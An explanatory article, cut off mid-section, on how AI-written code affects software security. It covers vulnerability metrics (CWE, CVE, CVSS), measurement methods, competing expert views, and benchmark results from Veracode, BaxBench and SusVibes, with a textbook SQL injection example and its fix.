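# Whether AI-written code is changing the security of software, and how this is measured

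## What a codebase's security is and how it is counted

AI-written code is code that a language model produced, even if a person later edited it. It now makes up a large share of new software. Researchers disagree about whether the codebases (all the source code behind a program) that include it are becoming safer or easier to attack. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people count different things under the same name.

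Programmers first got this kind of help in everyday work in 2021, when GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a person typed. That version of Copilot was a coding assistant, a tool that suggests or writes code while a person directs the work and accepts or rejects the result. Coding agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex followed in the first half of 2025. An agent plans, edits files, runs tests and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. From a written description of a task, it can produce a complete pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the codebase. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimated that 22% to 29% of them had adopted agents by February 2026. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests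 in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

Nobody has measured the share of new code that AI writes across the whole industry. The clearest current figure is for Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The figure was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). A broader but less certain figure comes from a survey by Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, and they expected 55% for 2026. All of them already used AI at work, so the average for all programmers is probably lower.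 EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns against averaging such figures, because they describe different populations and define AI's contribution differently. Outside observers have even less information, because much AI-written code carries no label. Amplifying (2026), which runs an index of coding agents, found a visible agent mark on only 17.8% of a sample of recent public pull requests.

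### One flaw, from the code to the public record

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. Suppose a shop's staff type a customer's name into a web page to look up that customer's orders. The orders sit in a database, and the program queries it in a language called SQL. A hurried programmer might build the query by joining strings, that is, pieces of text:

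```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

For the name Alice, this fetches the rows where the customer is `'Alice'`. An attacker who reaches the page types `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark closes the text that the programmer had opened, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
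```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the attacker gets every customer's orders. The safe version keeps the command and the name apart:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

In the safe version, the database receives a command with a placeholder, plus a value to fill it, and treats that value only as data. The same attack becomes a search for a customer whose name is a string of quotation marks, and finds nobody. The two versions behave alike for nearly every honest user (though a name like O'Brien would break the unsafe one), so a programmer who only checks that the page works may never notice the difference.

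Security researchers call this flaw SQL injection. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw, and MITRE's *CWE-89* is the official entry. MITRE says the catalogue lists weaknesses "that can become vulnerabilities", but not every weakness does. If the programmer had joined a fixed word into the query instead of a stranger's input, the code would have the same structure, but an attacker couldn't exploit it.

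A CVE is a numbered public record of one vulnerability in a specific product. In 2023 a criminal group stole files from organisations around the world through a SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer program called MOVEit. SQL injection is CWE-89, and the record for the MOVEit flaw is CVE-2023-34362. The shop's lookup page would probably never get a CVE, because the shop wrote it for itself and no one else installs it.

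Most CVEs also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. The person scoring a flaw answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a click by the victim, and how much data the attacker could read, alter or block. A formula turns the answers into a base score. Under the two newer versions of CVSS, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, or NVD, labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or higher "critical". Version 2 had no critical band, so anyone comparing "critical" counts over many years has to check which version produced them.

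The CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw is in itself. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the score measures severity, not risk, and CVSS has separate metrics for the threat and for the environment where the software runs. The same injection flaw can get the same base score in software that stores a hobby club's membership list and in software that stores a hospital's patient records.

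### The instruments and their errors

No one can directly measure how many vulnerabilities a codebase has. Researchers have four imperfect ways of finding some of them.

Static analysis, the automatic inspection of code for known flaw patterns without running it, is the cheapest method. For the shop's page, a static analysis tool would trace the typed name from the web form to the database call and raise an alert if nothing along the way made it safe. It can do this across millions of lines, but it is poor at finding flaws that have no recognizable pattern. Say the shop shows each customer an invoice at an address ending in 1042, and a customer who changes the number to 1043 gets someone else's. Each line of that code may be correct on its own, but the code never checks whether the customer is allowed to see the invoice. The tool can't detect that omission without information about who is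 supposed to see which invoice. The tool also raises false alarms, for instance over a joined string whose contents an earlier line has already restricted to digits.

These errors matter more in a comparison than in a single audit. Suppose a person and a model each write a program with ten real flaws. The person's flaws are injections and the model's are missing checks, which the tool is worse at detecting, so it finds eight of the person's flaws and four of the model's. The person's program then appears to have twice as many flaws. A tool that misses half of all flaws can still support a fair comparison if it misses the same share in both sets of code, but researchers have to test whether it does.

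An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. The tester sends `' OR '1'='1` to the lookup page and checks whether other people's orders come back. If they do, that is strong evidence of a vulnerability, though the real system may have a protection that the test bench lacks, such as a filter in front of the website. Missed vulnerabilities are the larger problem, because a pass means only that the program withstood the attacks someone thought to write. A program that does not work at all also passes, so a sensible tester checks in the same run that the page still finds Alice's orders. Exploit tests also need code that runs, with its database and settings in place, which is easy to arrange for a small exercise but hard for ten thousand projects gathered from the internet.

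Expert reviewers can find the invoice flaw because they can ask what the program is for. But they are slow and expensive, they tire, and two of them will often report different flaws in the same file. They may also report a flaw that looks dangerous in the code but that no attacker could reach in the running system. Knowing or guessing that a model wrote the code may bias their judgment, so careful researchers don't tell them who or what wrote it.

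The last method is to count CVEs, which are published records of flaws in real products rather than in laboratory exercises. But a CVE exists only if someone found the flaw, reported it and got it a number. Private code hardly appears, a flaw may go unnoticed for years, and some records are duplicates or describe behavior that the software's maintainers don't consider a vulnerability. The count also rises when people search harder. CyStack's *CWE-89* page, from a security company's database, lists 2,683 SQL injection records over 365 days, up 136% on the year before. Programmers may have written more injection flaws, or more people and AI tools may have looked for them, and the total alone doesn't show which.

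### Four meanings of "less secure"

A headline that AI is making software less secure could mean any of four things. One is that vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per unit of code (usually per thousand lines), has risen. Density is the natural measure for judging whoever writes the code, because writing more code does not in itself raise it. But padding lowers it. If a model takes 20,000 lines to do what a person does in 10,000, and makes the same ten mistakes, its code has half the density but is no safer for the owner.

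The claim may instead be about the total number of vulnerabilities. That is closer to what the owner cares about, since each one could let an attacker in and takes time to fix.

Neither the total number of flaws nor their density shows how severe or exposed they are. Ten injection flaws on a page open to the whole internet pose a greater risk than ten in a tool that only three employees can reach, but they count the same in both measures. CVSS scores help measure severity. To measure exposure, a researcher has to know where the software runs, which is rarely clear from the code alone.

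Finally, "less secure" may mean that attackers exploit more vulnerabilities. Few flaws are known to be exploited. Of the 2,683 SQL injection records in CyStack's count, 8 (about 0.3%) appear in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The true share could be higher, because the catalogue includes only cases for which CISA has evidence. Exploitation also depends on the attackers, so it can rise even when the software doesn't change.

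These measures can move in opposite directions, especially density and totals. A study can correctly find that AI-written code has fewer flaws per thousand lines while a company using such code has more flaws to fix than ever.

### The accounting identity

How density and totals fit together is a matter of bookkeeping. Over a year:

**next year's stock of vulnerabilities = this year's stock + (human lines × human density) + (AI lines × AI density) − vulnerabilities removed**

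The lines are those that people and models add during the year. The removals include flaws that someone patches and flaws that disappear when old code is deleted. The identity holds by definition, leaving aside flaws that arrive in other people's software and old code that becomes dangerous because its surroundings change. Using it to make predictions requires numbers for its terms.

A team that writes 100,000 lines of code a year without AI, at 1 vulnerability per 1,000 lines, introduces 100 vulnerabilities a year. With AI, the same team might write 300,000 lines of better code, at 0.7 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines.

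| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines in the year | 100,000 | 300,000 | three times as many |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 new lines | 1.0 | 0.7 | down 30% |
| Vulnerabilities introduced | 100 | 210 | more than doubled |

With three times the lines, density would have to fall by two thirds, to about 0.33, just to hold introductions at 100.

The 0.7 is an average over everything the team wrote, so the density of the AI-written part may be different. If people wrote 50,000 of the lines and introduced flaws at their old rate, they introduced 50 flaws. The other 160 came in with the 250,000 AI-written lines, which is 0.64 per 1,000. A researcher can split the average this way only if they know which lines AI wrote.

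The stock of vulnerabilities also depends on how many are fixed. Suppose the team starts the year with 500,000 lines containing 500 vulnerabilities and has the staff to fix 100 of them. Without AI, the stock stays at 500. With AI, it rises 22% to 610. If the fixes leave the code's length about the same, the codebase grows to 800,000 lines with AI, so the team appears to have improved when judged by density, which falls from 1 vulnerability per 1,000 lines to roughly 0.76.

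The tripling is an assumption, and the evidence on volume is mixed. EconoTimes reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the figure for a year earlier. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a codebase and may contain one line or ten thousand, so the amount of code may not have grown fivefold. Inside companies the effect looks smaller. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not increase by as much. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues read a change before accepting it. Reviewers took longer, made more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

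Review also affects the density terms, because a flaw that a reviewer catches never enters the stock. The densities in the identity describe code that a team has accepted, and the density of flaws in a model's raw output may be quite different.

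## Four views of what AI-written code is doing to software security

People on different sides of the debate mostly agree that the effect of AI-written code on software security depends on how much code models add, how flawed that code is compared with what people would have written, and how quickly people fix the flaws. They disagree about which of these will matter most, and some researchers think nobody can measure them yet.

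### Security is getting worse

Chris Wysopal has argued since at least 2024 that AI will bring a flood of vulnerable software. He co-founded Veracode, which tests other companies' code for security flaws, and in the 1990s he belonged to the L0pht, a Boston group of hackers. He sets out his reasoning most fully in an opinion piece, CyberScoop's *AI-generated code has made security debt a governance problem*, and in an interview, Strike Graph's *AI Coding Hype vs Reality* (2025). It runs like this:

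1. Models write vulnerabilities at about the rate people do, and that rate has stayed flat while models improved in other ways.
2. Developers who use AI write code faster.
3. Their capacity to review, test and repair code does not grow at the same pace.
4. So vulnerabilities arrive faster than teams can remove them, and the backlog grows.

Premise 1 comes from Veracode's tests, in which models introduced a vulnerability about 45% of the time. Wysopal calls that rate "very similar to a human level" and blames the training data. Models learn from millions of public projects that nobody checked, some of which were written before whole types of flaw were discovered. He suspects that the companies training the models select code that builds into a working program. That would explain why models have become much better at writing code that runs but no better at writing secure code. If he is right,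 the companies could also select training code for security, which he thinks could improve the models.

The flat rate may already be ending. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports that Veracode's October 2026 tests showed the first real gain, with flawed results down from 44% to 38%, nearly all of it in one kind of flaw. Wysopal's argument still holds, because it requires only that the rate fall more slowly than the volume of code rises. If flaws in real code fell by the same proportion as in the tests, a team that wrote 16% more code would have as many flaws as before.

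Wysopal's first premise has softened over time. SC Media's *AI will create a tidal wave of buggy vulnerable software*, which covered his argument in 2024, described AI-written code as less secure than human code. By September 2025 he was calling the two about equal, but he kept his conclusion because it rested on the volume of code. He estimated then that AI sped up coding by 1.5 to 2 times, and said this might reach 5 times within a year. He was still making the argument in October, in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap* (Wysopal, 2026).

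Premise 3 looks weaker, because the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found means somebody is still reading the code. The argument is stronger for teams under deadline pressure, where, as Wysopal says, developers may accept code that works without fully understanding how. The conclusion has some support from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which describes a backlog growing faster than teams can clear it, but a backlog can grow for reasons other than AI.

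Hanqing Zhao, a graduate researcher at Georgia Tech, reaches a similar conclusion from published vulnerabilities. He founded the Vibe Security Radar, which looks for CVEs that AI tools introduced and is named after "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write software without reading the result. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, he says that even teams that review code won't catch everything once a machine has written half of it. He also says that more AI code means more AI-introduced vulnerabilities. That is nearly true by definition and would hold even if AI-written code were much safer than the human code it replaced, so it doesn't by itself show that security is getting worse.

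In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao makes a stronger argument, that millions of developers using the same few models will end up with the same bugs in unrelated projects. An attacker who learns one pattern can then scan thousands of codebases for it. If he is right, AI-written code could be more dangerous than human code with the same density of bugs, because each pattern an attacker discovers would expose more projects. He adds that an agent building a feature can leave out a login check altogether, which is a design flaw rather than a mistake in one line.

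Veracode sells code scanning and an AI product that repairs the flaws its scanner finds, so Wysopal's advice to test and fix code quickly also promotes the company's products. Zhao's project gives the view some support from outside the industry, but he relies on a different kind of evidence, which has its own problems.

### The tool changes little

Gustavo Sandoval ran a controlled experiment on coding assistants because he thought people were running two claims together. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, distinguishes the claim that assistants generate insecure code from the claim that developers ship more insecure code when they use them. Assistants can suggest plenty of flaws without making the finished program any worse, because a person decides what goes into it. His reasoning, with one step added at the end, is this:

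1. Models suggest flawed code, but people edit, reject and rewrite what models suggest.
2. People also write flawed code on their own, so the useful comparison is between what developers ship with an assistant and what similar developers ship without one.
3. In that comparison, the difference is small.
4. So security depends less on the tool than on the skill of the people using it and the way they check their work.

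Sandoval supports premise 3 with his own study, in which student programmers with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. Premise 4 adds a further step. He asks instead which tasks, programming languages and types of flaw are affected when programmers use a model, and he expects that the result could reverse for website code that handles logins and database queries. He also warns that "no worse than control" doesn't mean safe, since both groups wrote many bugs.

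The case for skill comes from other sources. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) cites research that treats developers' expertise as a critical influence on how secure their code is. Although Zhao is alarmed, his advice that programmers review AI output as they would a junior developer's pull request fits premise 4 well. But even if expertise matters a great deal, the tool could matter too. Not every experiment supports premise 3, either. Egli and Balebako cite one by Perry and colleagues in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one.

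Premise 1 now fits practice least well, because it describes a programmer who reads suggestions as they come. A person directing a coding agent may see only the finished pull request, and a vibe coder may see no code at all. When nobody edits the model's output, it ships unchanged, and an experiment on people who did edit can't show how secure it will be.

Sandoval's view is compatible with Wysopal's. Wysopal accepts that AI-written and human code have about the same density of flaws, but he is concerned with the total number in a codebase. If AI tripled the output of the team in the earlier example without changing that density, the team would introduce 300 vulnerabilities a year instead of 100.

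### AI will leave software more secure

The companies that build the leading models hold a more hopeful view, and so do some people who only use those models. They look mainly at the flaws already sitting in old software, most of which people wrote:

1. Existing software contains a large but finite number of vulnerabilities.
2. AI can now find them about as well as the best human researchers, and much more cheaply.
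3. AI can also repair flaws, rewrite old code to rule out whole types of them, and catch new ones before release.
4. Defenders will use these abilities sooner or better than attackers, and the repairs will reach users in time.
5. So, after a difficult transition, software will be more secure than it was before AI.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the boldest case for the first two premises. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that were found by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations. Mozilla argues that attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. When only scarce experts could find the hard ones, an attacker could spend months on a single flaw and reasonably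 hope that defenders had missed it. Once a machine can find the same flaws cheaply, defenders can find them too. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes the claim that defenders can "finally find them all" to Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley.

But the number of bugs can be finite and still hopelessly large. In *AI and Secure Code Generation* (2025), Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2024, and Dan Geer, a veteran security researcher, ask whether software bugs are sparse or dense. They point out that removing one bug is real progress if there are six, but not if there are 6,000. Firefox's history doesn't settle the question. An earlier Anthropic model led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs, and then Mythos Preview found 271 more. That doesn't suggest the bugs were running out, though the second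 model was also far better at finding them.

Google DeepMind's *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), which bears on premise 3, describes an agent that had supplied 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Human researchers reviewed every fix. The agent also rewrites code that has no known flaw. In an image library called libwebp, it added annotations that make the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, insert checks on memory boundaries. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and the checks stop an attacker from using this to gain control. This kind of repair can work even if flaws are dense, because nobody has to find each overflow first.

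Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the program that gave Mythos Preview to defenders, makes a claim about new code too. It says that the abilities that make models dangerous also make them invaluable for "producing new software with far fewer security bugs". This claim bears more directly on AI-written code than any other in this view, but it has the least evidence. Anthropic's evidence is about finding and exploiting flaws, and a model that can spot a flaw when asked to look for one may still write the same flaw when asked only for a working page. According to Vonk, the two top scorers in Veracode's October tests, which gave no security instructions, still failed 27% of the time.

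The hopeful case could most easily fail at premise 4, as its supporters acknowledge. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the independent security researcher Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, expect the same result in the long run. They compare the technology to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many random inputs and watching for crashes. People once feared that fuzzing would help attackers, and it did, but it is now a standard defensive tool.

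Yet when Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because experts were checking the most serious reports by hand to avoid overwhelming maintainers. Publishing a fix also puts anyone who hasn't installed it at risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview could turn a CVE number and the commit that fixed the flaw into a working attack without help, a job that used to take a skilled person days or weeks. The security company SRLabs argues more generally in *AI verification bottleneck* that making code and bug reports easier to produce doesn't improve security until people validate, fix, release and install the changes.

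OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a race in which defenders have a head start while the best models remain ahead of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It proposes having agents continuously find flaws and prepare tested fixes. The most capable models therefore favor defense only if their owners control who uses them and defenders use the time this gives them.

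All three companies have money at stake. Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview once participants had used up their free credits. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* called Aardvark, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities, "defender-first". OpenAI later developed it into Codex Security, a product for business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). Google Cloud markets CodeMender to its own customers. The same companies sell the agents that write new code, so they can earn money both when vulnerabilities are added and when they are fixed. Mozilla works with Anthropic, though the results also affect its own browser. Schneier's agreement counts for more because he isn't selling one of these tools, but it is a conditional judgment, not a measurement.

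Mozilla is optimistic, but it warns, in line with Wysopal's view, that as AI does more of the development, codebases may outgrow people's ability to understand them, and bugs may become complex faster than tools get better at finding them. Firefox also has a full-time security team and early access to the best models. A small company with neither could be accumulating flaws while Firefox is removing them.

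### The data cannot show the direction

Other researchers doubt that anyone has the evidence to choose among these forecasts. No single one of them makes the whole case, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To say which way AI is pushing security, researchers must either know which code AI wrote or compare people and models under the same conditions.
2. In public code, they usually can't tell who or what wrote a given line.
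3. In comparisons on set tasks, people and models have usually worked under different conditions, and the results conflict.
4. Even an accurate count of flaws would not show which ones an attacker can use.
5. So present data cannot show whether AI is making software more or less secure.

Zhao provides much of the support for premise 2. Some tools sign their commits, others leave no trace, and many programmers remove the signatures. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he says his count of AI-linked CVEs is a lower bound and not a ratio, because a case with no sign of AI may still involve AI. He believes that things are getting worse, and also says his own numbers can't be used to work out AI's share of the damage. Both positions are reasonable, but his belief has to rest on something other than the tracker's ratio.

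Egli and Balebako, at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, argue for premise 3. They want comparisons to be "species-fair", with equivalent tasks and constraints for people and models. They object, for example, that one large study had models work from descriptions its researchers had extracted from finished human code, so the models arguably started with a different task. They say the findings of such studies contradict each other on whether people or models write more secure code, and they offer software for running fairer comparisons.

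Premise 4, which again concerns exposure, comes from Aitel and Geer, who call a flaw a hazard and count it as a risk only if an attacker can exploit it. They wrote in June 2025 that experts no longer knew whether AI-written code was safer, riskier or just vulnerable in different ways. They also saw many obstacles to a model becoming better than even an average person at reading code for bugs. That view dated quickly, as ten months later Mozilla was ranking a model with the world's best researchers. Their doubt about whether AI-written code is safer or riskier has lasted longer, because better bug-finding doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the bugs.

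Still, premise 5 is too strong if it covers every kind of evidence. An experimenter who gives AI assistants to half the participants knows who had one, and a company can measure whether its backlog is growing without knowing who wrote the code. Missing authorship data mainly prevents researchers from attributing an observed decline or improvement in software to AI-written code.

### Where the views part

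These disagreements come down to questions that evidence could answer:

1. Are models writing flawed code less often, and does the improvement reach the kinds of flaw they handle worst? Repeating the same tests on successive models would show this.
2. When a person and a model get the same task with the same information, whose code has more vulnerabilities?
3. Do developers ship more vulnerabilities with AI than without it? The answer may differ between someone who edits an assistant's suggestions and someone who accepts an agent's work unread.
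4. Is accepted code growing faster than the capacity to review and repair it? Wysopal's argument fails for any team where the answer is no.
5. How much public code did AI write, and how much of it do current detection methods miss?
6. Do AI-introduced flaws make up a larger share of published vulnerabilities than AI-written code makes up of the software in which people look for them?
7. Do projects built with the same models contain the same flaws more often than projects that people wrote independently?
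8. Are the flaws in old software few enough to run out? If they are, repeated searches of a codebase should turn up fewer and fewer, even when the searcher improves.
9. Do fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws, outside as well as inside the best-staffed projects?

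## How often models write vulnerable code in tests

Researchers usually measure how often a model writes vulnerable code by giving it a set of small programming tasks and checking each answer for flaws. They report the result as a single percentage, such as the 45% in Wysopal's argument. That percentage depends at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the model.

### From prompt to verdict

Much of the debate rests on one series of tests, which Veracode began in 2025. Each task is a single function with some of its lines replaced by a comment describing what they should do, according to Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025). In one example, a Python function opens a database, and the comment asks for every column of the "users" table where the ID matches the one supplied. The model receives only this code and an instruction to fill the gap. It can write the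 query safely with a placeholder or unsafely by joining strings. Veracode then runs its own static analysis tool on the completed function, and the model fails if the tool finds the flaw that the task was designed to test for.

Veracode's test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. Veracode wrote each task so that either secure or insecure code could complete it. It left out flaws such as path manipulation, in which an attacker gets a program to open the wrong file, because a model can't fully prevent that without knowing which files the application is supposed to use. It also chose flaws that its tool detects accurately, so that nobody would have to check the results by hand.

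Veracode deliberately leaves security out of its prompts. It argues that programmers mostly think about what their code should do and don't always notice when a request has security implications. That is a fair description of many programmers, but leaving security out means the test measures what a model does by default. A model may be able to write more secure code when asked to.

The basic design dates from 2021, when Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested the first version of Copilot in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They wrote 89 scenarios in which a programmer could easily introduce a known weakness, and had Copilot complete each one many times. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. In 2023, Vahid Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python part with newer versions of Copilot, and the vulnerable share fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. Newer models have long since replaced those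 in both studies, so these results don't describe today's tools.

A 2021 experiment by Pearce and colleagues is still useful because it shows how a prompt can affect the security of the answer. They gave Copilot 17 versions of a single database task. Most changes to the wording made little difference, but the code already in the file mattered a lot, and Copilot's new queries tended to match the existing ones, whether safe or unsafe. Veracode removes the surrounding code for this reason, to test what a model writes without an example to imitate, although real codebases nearly always contain examples, good or bad.

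### Veracode's results since 2025

Two of the four flaws Veracode tested for, SQL injection and weak cryptography, are fairly easy to avoid by habit. Weak cryptography means encrypting or scrambling data with an outdated method that attackers know how to break.

The other two depend on where text came from. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, a website displays a stranger's text without neutralizing it first. If someone registers at the shop with a small program as their name, that program runs in the browser of any employee who opens the customer list. In log injection, the program writes the stranger's text into its log, the record of events. An attacker types a name, a line break and then a fake entry, and anyone who later investigates the break-in may mistake the fake entry for a genuine one.

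ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* gives the breakdown by flaw for the first round, in July 2025. The 2026 figures come from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* and *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, and, for October, from Vonk. The percentages are pass rates, so higher is better.

| Round | Headline average | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | XSS | Log injection |
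|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 85.6% | 80.4% | 13.5% | 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% |

The headline average describes none of these flaws well, and it depends on which flaws are tested. Going by the October rates, the same models would have passed about 86% of the tasks in a test with only the first two flaws, and about 15% in a test with only the last two. A newspaper could report either figure as the security of AI-written code. Results also vary by programming language. In October the models passed 31% of the Java tasks and between 57% and 64% of the tasks in each of the other languages. Veracode suspects that models have learned from too much old Java code, though Vonk notes that the October report has no conclusive explanation.

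Veracode says models score low on XSS and log injection because they are good at recognizing patterns but bad at following data through a program. That is plausible, but the design of the tasks may also contribute. A model that sees a single function often can't tell whether a value came from an untrusted source or from a trusted part of the program, and Veracode acknowledges that a model might not be able to work out which values need cleaning. The model could clean every value, but text that a program cleans twice can come out garbled.

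The scanner might also contribute. It doesn't track the different paths through a program's if-statements, so it could flag a function that rejects dangerous input before logging it. Veracode, which sells the scanner, considers it highly accurate for these four flaws. An independent check of a few hundred of the XSS and log injection verdicts would be useful, because those two flaws account for most of the failures.

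### Whether October 2026 broke the plateau

The average pass rate barely changed for more than a year, but some models improved. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of the tasks and GPT-5 passed 70%, while the newest models from Anthropic, Google, Qwen and xAI passed between 49% and 59% (Veracode, 2025). The top score had not risen by July 2026, when the best model in the new round, GPT-5.5, passed 68%.

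In the October 2026 round, models averaged 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the lead at 73%. The previous high was 72%, according to Veracode's summer infographic, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), although Veracode (2026) gave it as 68% when announcing the new record. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so the new record beats the old one by about one task. If the 80 tasks are a sample of the similar tasks Veracode could have written, the margin of error on one model's score is roughly 10 points in either direction.

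The best models score about the same as they did a year earlier, but more models have caught up with them. In July, six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. In October, the average across 18 models was well above that range, although the weakest still scored between 44% and 50%. Vonk points out that the two rounds tested different sets of models, so part of the six-point gain may come from Veracode's choice of models.

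Veracode's headline pass rates also don't match its breakdowns. If each type of flaw still has 20 of the 80 tasks, the average of the four pass rates should be close to the headline figure. For October 2026, Vonk calculated an average of 50.4%, against a headline of 62%, and found no explanation in Veracode's post. The gap was there from the start, as the four rates for July 2025 average 48% against a headline of 55%. Breakdowns by type of model have the same problem. In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gave an average of 51% for models specialized in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones, but no mix of those two groups can average the headline 56%.

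The headline figure and the breakdowns probably cover different sets of models or answers. If the breakdowns include older models, they will lag behind the results of the newest models, which may have improved on XSS by much more than the three points in the table. If the breakdowns don't include older models, the six-point gain is hard to explain, because three points on a quarter of the tasks adds less than one point to the total.

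The average no longer seems to be flat, though it is hard to say how much it has changed. Models have become better at avoiding XSS but no better at avoiding log injection. Vonk suggests that XSS has improved because modern web frameworks neutralize text by default, so a model that has seen enough recent code will often write safe code without working out where the text came from. Wysopal also doesn't think the XSS gains prove that models can follow user input through a program.

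### Tests that also require working code

Veracode checks that the code compiles but not that it does what the comment describes, so a model could pass the database task by leaving out the query. Veracode reviewed a small subset of the answers by hand and found this extremely rare, which is plausible when the model only has to fill in a few lines. With larger programs, a test has to check both security and function, because there are many more ways for code to be secure without doing what was asked.

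BaxBench, which Mark Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2025, tests the security of web applications written by models. Each model writes a complete back end, the part of an application that runs on the server and handles its data. The researchers run ordinary tests to check whether it works, then attack it with exploits that security experts wrote for that kind of application. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, wrote a working program about 60% of the time. Across the models, the researchers exploited roughly half of the working programs.

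SusVibes, from later in 2025, is closer to how people use coding agents now. The agent gets a whole open-source project and a request for a new feature, and the project's own tests check whether the result works and is secure. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the 200 requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. The models in both studies are also out of date.

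A July 2026 study by Kabanov, funded by Checkmarx, found the same gap. Depending on the model, 83% to 95% of the AI-written solutions worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and were secure. This means that at most about 43% of any model's working solutions were secure. Checkmarx sells code-scanning tools, so it benefits from alarming results, as Veracode does, but academic groups found the same pattern in BaxBench and SusVibes.

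These scores differ too much (10.5% in one test, 73% in another) for the tests to be measuring the same thing. Part of the difference comes from the size of the programs. If a program has five places where a flaw could appear, and the model gets each one wrong 10% of the time, about 41% of its programs will have at least one flaw. The same model would fail only 10% of the time on tasks with one such place. A test of whole applications will therefore nearly always produce worse scores than a test of single functions, even if the model's error rate at each place is the same.

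The tests also count different failures. Veracode's scanner checks for one flaw per task. BaxBench tries several exploits, and a missing login check can make a program fail. A score for "working and secure" counts code that doesn't work as a failure, so it can improve a lot because more of the code works, even if the model is no better at avoiding vulnerabilities.

Another reason for the low score on SusVibes is that every task is a feature that human programmers once implemented with a vulnerability, which the project later had to fix. The tasks are therefore useful for testing whether models avoid mistakes that people have made, but they are a poor sample of ordinary programming.

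### What changes the rate

The prompt is the simplest thing to change. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, tested the effect of changing it on code that uses Java's built-in functions for encryption and secure connections. A programmer can easily misuse these by calling the right function with a key that is too short or a password written into the code. Lu and colleagues reused the tasks from an earlier study by Mousavi and colleagues, which had found such misuse in around 70% of ChatGPT's programs.

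The researchers had GPT-5.5 and an older open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, write programs for 12 jobs, such as storing a key or checking a website's certificate. They worded each job three ways, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording under each of 11 conditions, for a total of 23,760. They counted a program as valid if it compiled and used the required functions, then checked the valid ones for misuses with a detection tool and by hand. The table gives the share of valid programs with at least one misuse.

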